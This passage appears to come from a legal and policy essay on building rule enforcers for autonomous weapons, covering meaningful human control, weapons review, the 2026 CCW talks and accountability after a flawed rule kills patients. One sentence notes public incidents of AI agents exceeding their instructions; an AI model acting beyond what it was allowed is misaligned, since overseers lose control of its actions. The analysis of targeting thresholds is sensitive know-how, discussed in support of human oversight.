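Anderson and colleagues distinguish two reasons that critics of autonomous weapons give for leaving these judgements to people. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, argues that such weapons will never perform adequately because there are limits to what anyone can program. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, argues that it is morally wrong to entrust robots with decisions about whom to attack.

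Asaro argues that the law requires people to consider the lives at stake, and that a process in which nobody does so fails this requirement even if it kills fewer civilians. A machine that recognised civilians better than any soldier should therefore advise the soldier. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) similarly said in a provisional text that humans must validate judgements such as weighing civilian casualties against military advantage, because these are also moral judgements.

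Schmitt doubts that a human decision adds as much protection as the critics suppose. In 1994, US fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. Aboard the *Vincennes*, the computers correctly showed that the Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Pilots also routinely fire beyond-visual-range weapons at aircraft without being able to judge anyone's intentions, and he says nobody seriously calls those weapons unlawful. Sassòli goes further, arguing that targeting decisions involve no subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. He also thinks it is more reasonable to expect respect for the law from someone designing a weapon in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier on the battlefield. On this approach, the law requires certain results,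 and people can reason about how to meet them before the weapon is switched on.

Sharkey's argument is strong for a weapon in a town but fails for an interceptor aimed at missiles on the open sea, where a program can apply the rule of distinction by look-up and observation. The argument is also a prediction, and better sensors keep weakening the part that rests on missing facts. For questions of value, "cannot" is the wrong word, because a program can easily output an acceptable number of deaths. Nothing makes that number correct, but the same is true of a colonel's. Other people can, however, question, overrule and punish a colonel, and this advantage supports Asaro's argument more than Sharkey's.

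Asaro's principle makes sense as a proposal for a new treaty, which is what he wants, but it is less convincing as a reading of existing law. Article 57 applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack" and does not require anyone to deliberate before every shot. For many years, US forces have operated the Aegis and Patriot air defences, which can engage targets without further human input. But these systems mainly defend against missiles, so they are a weak precedent for weapons that select people.

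Sassòli's claim about value judgements is hard to reconcile with the experiment on collateral harm described earlier, in which experts who read the same scenario accepted very different death tolls. His case also depends on certain conditions, including that states first agree on how to interpret several rules for machines and how to compare a machine's performance with a human's.

Schmitt thinks it unlikely that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage robustly. He suggests that people set a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target beforehand, and says this limit would have to be "very conservative" because advantage depends heavily on context. His argument works if a person has considered the kind of situation in which the weapon is later used. That is plausible when the weapon operates for an hour over desert, but much less plausible when it operates for a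 week over a city.

He would also let software adjust the limit, for instance by raising it when the weapon finds a concentration of tanks instead of a single one. This could undo the caution of the original limit. Wrongly lowering the limit means a missed strike, while wrongly raising it means the deaths of civilians whom the original limit would have protected. A careful designer would therefore let the software lower the limit but leave any increase to a person.

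Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, reports that proponents of autonomous weapons still make a humanitarian case for them, much as Arkin did. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that he and his critics will ever agree about the weapons' potential.

### Encoding only what is clearly forbidden

Designers can avoid much of this dispute by encoding less. Under a conservative strategy, they write rules only for attacks that are clearly forbidden. If a rule matches, the enforcer blocks the attack. If none matches, the enforcer does not treat this as permission. It holds the weapon and refers the proposal to a person, who must approve that particular strike. With *F* for each clear prohibition, the rule is

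$$\text{release} \rightarrow \neg(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_n) \land \mathsf{once}_{\leq 5\text{min}}\,\text{approved}$$

Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a possible weapon that would select targets and fire by itself if it estimated that collateral damage would stay within a certain level. It would request higher authorisation only if the estimate exceeded that level.

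As an example of the conservative strategy, take an enemy observation post in a grain silo beside a market. The enforcer blocks a strike if any of these is true:

- The silo is on the no-strike list.
- The latest image is more than ten minutes old.
- Someone at the post is making a listed surrender signal.
- The estimate exceeds 40 civilian deaths.

A panel of lawyers chose 40 because none of them could defend a higher number of deaths for such a target. Most of them would object even if the number were much lower.

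| Time | Situation | Does a prohibition apply? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | The latest image is 25 minutes old | Yes | The enforcer blocks the strike, and the drone takes a new image |
| 09:46 | The market is open, and the estimate is six deaths | No | The officer refuses, because the market closes at noon |
| 12:30 | The stalls are empty, and the estimate is close to zero | No | The officer approves |
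| 12:31 | With the munition in the air, two soldiers come out with their hands up | Yes | The enforcer diverts the munition to an empty field |

At 09:46, an enforcer that allowed every strike not on its list of prohibitions would have let the drone kill about six people to destroy a post that could wait until the afternoon. The officer decided whether six deaths were excessive and whether waiting was feasible, so the software didn't have to. At 12:31 the software may have stopped a lawful attack, since other soldiers in the silo had not surrendered, but the officer can consider a new attack.

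### When a passed check looks like approval

At 12:30 the officer's screen shows that none of the four prohibitions applies. After seeing a few hundred such screens, an officer may start to read this as "the strike is legal". The casualty cut-offs may have been misread in a similar way. They determined only who had to approve a strike, but commanders apparently wanted them partly to end arguments with lawyers. Planners may also learn what triggers the prohibitions and adjust their proposals until the estimate comes out at 39.

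The screen could list what the enforcer has not checked, such as whether the harm is excessive and whether a later strike would suffice, and require the officer to answer each point in writing. A force could also test whether the enforcer makes officers less careful. Its exercises could include unlawful strikes that match none of the prohibitions, with only half the officers shown the enforcer's result. If the officers who saw the result approved more of these strikes, the enforcer would be weakening the human judgement the strategy depends on.

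### Too little time to judge

In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell summarises Sharkey's proposed conditions for meaningful human control. The person in control must be fully aware of the context of the specific attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have the power to abort the attack, and have time to deliberate. O'Connell, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, thinks requiring this much human involvement amounts to one.

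Time for proper judgement is the hardest to provide. If 12 drones each propose a strike every 20 minutes, a single officer receives 36 proposals an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If each judgement takes ten minutes, the force needs six officers or must drop 30 of the 36 proposals.

Armed forces may be under pressure to do neither. Anderson and Waxman expect that someone will build weapons that fire at anyone who is shooting, without regard for civilians nearby, because such weapons are much easier to make than lawful ones. The speed needed to counter these indiscriminate weapons could create demand for more autonomy. If an enemy can jam the radio link, designers may also build weapons that don't use one, which would leave the enforcer unable to consult a human operator.

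Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, accepts that people can practise quick ethical reactions but cannot speed up deliberate reasoning. Devitt therefore proposes that commanders do the reasoning earlier, in an "advance control directive" modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would study fast operations in slowed-down simulations, with expert advice, and then specify what the system may do.

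This would probably produce better decisions than 100 seconds in front of a screen, at least in situations the simulations covered. But a patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, while a commander's would decide what may happen to other people, who had no say in it. The commander's directive would also be written before the events it governs, so it would have the same open texture that made the original standard hard to encode.

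An enforcer could at least reject any approval that arrives less than three minutes after the proposal. This would stop the fastest rubber-stamping, though an officer could still wait three minutes without reviewing the proposal. If nobody answers, the enforcer should hold fire at the silo. A ship with 20 seconds to launch an interceptor can't use this procedure and needs a narrow rule, written in advance, that permits it to fire at missiles.

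## Who must approve an encoded rule, and who answers when it fails?

A navy that writes a rule letting a ship fire at missiles without further approval has made a legal decision in advance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the treaty's main check on such decisions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

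The state carries out this review itself. No outside body inspects the result, and the Protocol doesn't require the state to publish it. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

### Reviewing a weapon that comes in parts

Article 36 works best for a weapon that stays the same after it leaves the factory, such as an artillery shell. A weapon that uses machine learning and a runtime enforcer has at least three parts that can change separately.

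| What changes | Example | Why a review might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The learned model | An update labels pickup trucks with ladders as military vehicles | Nobody has touched the rules |
| The enforcer | A new version treats "unknown" as "false" | It looks like a routine software fix |
| The rule set | The empty space required around a tank shrinks from 500 metres to 50 | It looks like an order to the crew |

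An enforcer isn't a weapon on its own, and armed forces normally treat rules of engagement (ROE) as orders. Military lawyers check those orders, but not through a weapons review. Yet changing a distance in an encoded rule from 500 metres to 50 could kill more civilians than a new model would.

It makes more sense to decide whether a change needs review by its effect than by the component changed. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's draft *Rolling text* (2025) calls for states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have. By that test, the new distance needs a review even though it is a single number in a file.

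Rules of engagement (ROE) change too often for lawyers to review every combination. Twenty optional rules, each on or off, give more than a million combinations. But if every optional rule is a plain prohibition, lawyers can review the weapon once with all of them off, because switching any of them on can only remove actions from the permitted set they have already examined.

This shortcut fails if one of the options is an exception or a permission, because turning that option on permits more actions. It also doesn't show how often each action occurs. For example, if a new rule blocks the smaller munition, the planner may use the larger one more often.

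A weapon that keeps learning in the field is harder to approve. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such a system almost certainly can't undergo the testing that armed forces need before they field a weapon. The GGE's draft would have states ensure that a system can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. A locked rule file would meet that condition, but the classifier that evaluates the file's predicates could still drift.

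Engineers can at least make sure the weapon runs the approved version. They can compute cryptographic fingerprints of the model, the enforcer and the permanent rules, and prevent the weapon from arming if any fingerprint differs from the one the reviewers signed.

### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 sets out US policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Lundgren and Wood, writing in November 2026, take their US definition of an autonomous weapon from the January 2023 edition, and it is much like the ICRC's. According to Outlook India, the directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but its existence doesn't show that all US systems involve people to the same degree.

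The 2023 edition requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before fielding. It exempts some categories, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects. The navy's interceptor would therefore probably not need the senior review, but it would still need a legal review.

The directive does not require an enforcer. Its closest requirement is the limit on engagements mentioned earlier, which in the 2023 edition covers area as well as time. An enforcer could meet this requirement with a clock and a map, but so could a few lines of code inside the flight software, which would lack the separation that makes an enforcer trustworthy.

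The directive's rules on later changes are more useful here, because they require developers to retest modified software to confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features. If the Pentagon counted the enforcer as such a feature, developers would have to retest the model and enforcer together after each model update. But the directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can amend it without approval from Congress or other countries.

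### What states agreed in November 2026

At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to write a document explaining which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how to implement them. They did not decide whether the document will be legally binding. The fullest account of the conference is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

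| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | A non-binding document | First edition by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal by Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of the parties | 25 in 2027 |
| What the conference adopted | A document whose legal nature stays open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

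The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open (A News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). But the group must work by consensus, so one objection can stop it from recommending a protocol. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN committee for a resolution urging negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained.

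No text from these talks obliges a state to put technical limits on a weapon. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that the agreement creates no new restrictions. The nearest thing to a requirement is a set of "elements" that the GGE adopted on 4 September and the conference endorsed. They list measures for complying with humanitarian law: suitable limits on target types, duration, area and the scale of an operation, and a way to deactivate the weapon where possible.

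The December 2025 draft also mentioned the number of engagements. An enforcer could check most of these limits, but the elements are not a treaty, and the word "suitable" lets each state choose its own numbers. Before the group adopted the elements, Turkey's delegate said that they create no new obligations and that each state will conduct legal reviews under its own existing duties, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the 4 September session.

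A weapon falls outside the elements if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. At the same session, the chair explained that they may also choose a specific group, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category and the system picks its own targets within it, the elements still cover the weapon. An enforcer with a rule as narrow as "engage only tanks of this type in this valley" would therefore still be part of a lethal autonomous weapon.

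### Is existing law enough?

In a working paper for the GGE's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those "designed or used to target humans directly". Among other restrictions, it would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. In December, after the conference, the ICRC's law and policy blog returned to the ban on anti-personnel systems in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

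These proposals would make encoding much easier. A ban on targeting people would remove the need to encode direct participation in hostilities, with its questions about intention, and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would remove the need to encode "use" and "purpose". The remaining rule would be close to the narrow one for tanks and warships described earlier, with the same difficulty over civilians nearby. The words "or used" matter because the same drone could attack tanks or people depending on one entry in its rule file.

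States did not accept either prohibition. The December 2025 draft would have banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

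Austria made its remarks at a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. There, Russia said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The United States argued in November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It prefers a non-binding document because states can revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification.

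The American point about revision is fair, since a treaty that fixed a maximum duration or a required sensor could soon be out of date. But the claim that existing law suffices is hard to defend once someone has to program it. The law doesn't specify how much doubt protects a person, how many deaths are excessive or whether oil for export is a military objective, and an enforcer has to be programmed with an answer to each. If each country's armed forces choose these answers alone, they will produce the "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that Austria warned of.

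A binding protocol would not fully solve this either, because it would bind only the states that joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the GGE's text, but a protocol without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the states whose weapons matter most. A non-binding document that both followed might change more rule files than such a protocol, though either could abandon it in a war.

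### Evidence for a reviewer

Whichever rules apply, a reviewer needs evidence of what the weapon will do. In 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme, which does not build weapons, aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to operate in it. Its contractors build software that generates many variations of a scenario across a range of difficulty.

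A test of an anti-tank weapon might begin with a lone tank in a desert, then add a shepherd 300 metres away, then a rifle on the shepherd's back, then the tank's crew climbing out with their hands up. The reviewer would learn where the weapon starts to fail, which is more useful than a single average score.

A scenario's difficulty is hard to measure. If a scenario is difficult because it involves weighing civilian deaths, a benchmark needs agreed answers, and the experts in the experiment on collateral harm could not supply them. A scenario that is easy for a person may also be hard for a machine. For example, a pedestrian in bright glare poses no ethical dilemma, but the glare can prevent a vision network from detecting the pedestrian.

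Arkin, who built the ethical governor, has since worked with colleagues on a method for assessing legal and ethical readiness. Engineers already rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9 on a scale that NASA developed. A legal rating can't depend on the weapon alone, because a system that is ready for the open sea may be unfit for a harbour. To be useful to a reviewer, the rating would have to specify the mission, the rule set and the model version, and lapse when any of them changed.

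The scenarios Lopez Conte compiled, mentioned earlier as a test for narrow rules, cover several domains of warfare. Lawyers would have to judge each scenario only once, because the right answer depends on the facts and the law, not the software. Testers could then check every new version of the weapon against the same answers. Because the scenarios are public, developers could tune a system to pass them, so reviewers would also need unpublished variations.

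### When an approved rule permits an unlawful attack

The five hospital rules discussed earlier mistakenly required a warning only if someone had entered that one was due. Suppose an armed force approves and loads those rules. A mortar crew fires from the hospital courtyard, but nobody enters that a warning is due. The enforcer therefore lets an autonomous drone attack without one, and eleven patients die.

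**The commander** activated the weapon, and may have broken the duty of precautions by relying on the enforcer without checking whether anyone had warned the hospital. Convicting the commander of a crime would be much harder. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal in *Galić* accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but not mere negligence. A commander who trusted a system that the force's own lawyers had approved would rarely look reckless.

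Command responsibility does little to close this gap. It holds leaders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a program is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. But once a commander has read a report on the first strike, using the same rules for a second could well be reckless.

**The rule's author** may be an engineer at a private company who wrote the formula two years earlier. The omission was at worst careless, which is not a war crime. A civil claim could also fail. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A formula signed by military lawyers is about as precise as a specification can be, so formal rules may make it easier for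 a contractor to escape liability.

**The legal reviewer** approved a rule set whose error would have shown up in the eight-case test described earlier. The force could discipline the reviewer, but bad advice given in good faith is not normally a crime. The reviewer may also have assumed that the engineers had run the test, while the engineers may have assumed that the lawyers had read the rule. To prevent this, the force could name one person who is responsible for the legal reading of each rule, another for making sure the formula matches that reading, and a third for entering each fact during operations.

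**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible in law. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. Victims don't need to prove that any individual committed a crime, but they may struggle to find a court that will hear them, because states generally have immunity in each other's courts.

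The GGE's December draft says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and tells states to ensure individual accountability and investigate incidents. This rules out blaming the software, but the draft does not say which of the three people should answer when each did part of the work.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues from the civil law of negligence that an organisation that deploys an AI agent can't use the agent's unpredictability as a defence. The defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it would happen, and incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions are already public. The argument could help the families of the 11 patients in a civil claim, if a court would hear it, but it would not help a prosecutor, who has to prove what a particular person knew or intended.

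### What an audit log adds

Investigators could not trace the mistake without a record of what the enforcer did. An ordinary log might contain the proposed attack, the verdict and the time. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that such technical records can show that a system had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible, under what authority the system acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

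The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check each of the system's acts against "smart legal instruments", which are legal documents with clauses that a machine can evaluate. These instruments can refer to the law in force at the time of the act. The proposal's definition of an AI agent expressly includes autonomous weapons. In its section on defence, the mission plan becomes a smart legal instrument, and the chain of command includes an "Accountable Officer".

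Applied to the drone, a mission plan of this sort could contain the authorised area, the hours, the target types and the required approvals, each with the name of the officer who set it. The log entry for the strike could then show:

- which version of the hospital rules was loaded, and who had approved it
- that "hospital" and "harmful" were true and that nobody had entered "due"
- which officer had the task of entering that fact
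- who activated the drone, and when

With such a record, investigators could find the missing fact in minutes and reproduce the verdict by running the same rules on the same inputs. They could also search earlier missions for strikes that the rules allowed for the same reason. If another drone is still flying with those rules, this work matters more than assigning blame.

The log would not show whether the officer should have known that a warning was due, or whether the reviewer's failure to test the rule was reasonable. It would also record any classifier mistake as fact. Naming an accountable officer is risky too, because a force could give the title to a junior officer who had no say in the rules and no time to check them.

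*Law at the Speed of AI* lists defence use as a limit of its design, and its open questions include a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation. All three would be needed before the design was used in a weapon. An enemy who could alter the registry or forge a revocation might disarm a drone in flight or make an unlawful order look authorised.

The design also relies on an independent registry, and few armed forces would store mission plans with an outsider during a war. They could instead deposit a cryptographic hash of each log, which would reveal later tampering without disclosing the contents. But a hash would not make the force release the log. A force could at least send a full copy to a military prosecutor outside the chain of command, so that the unit that fired is not the only one holding the evidence.
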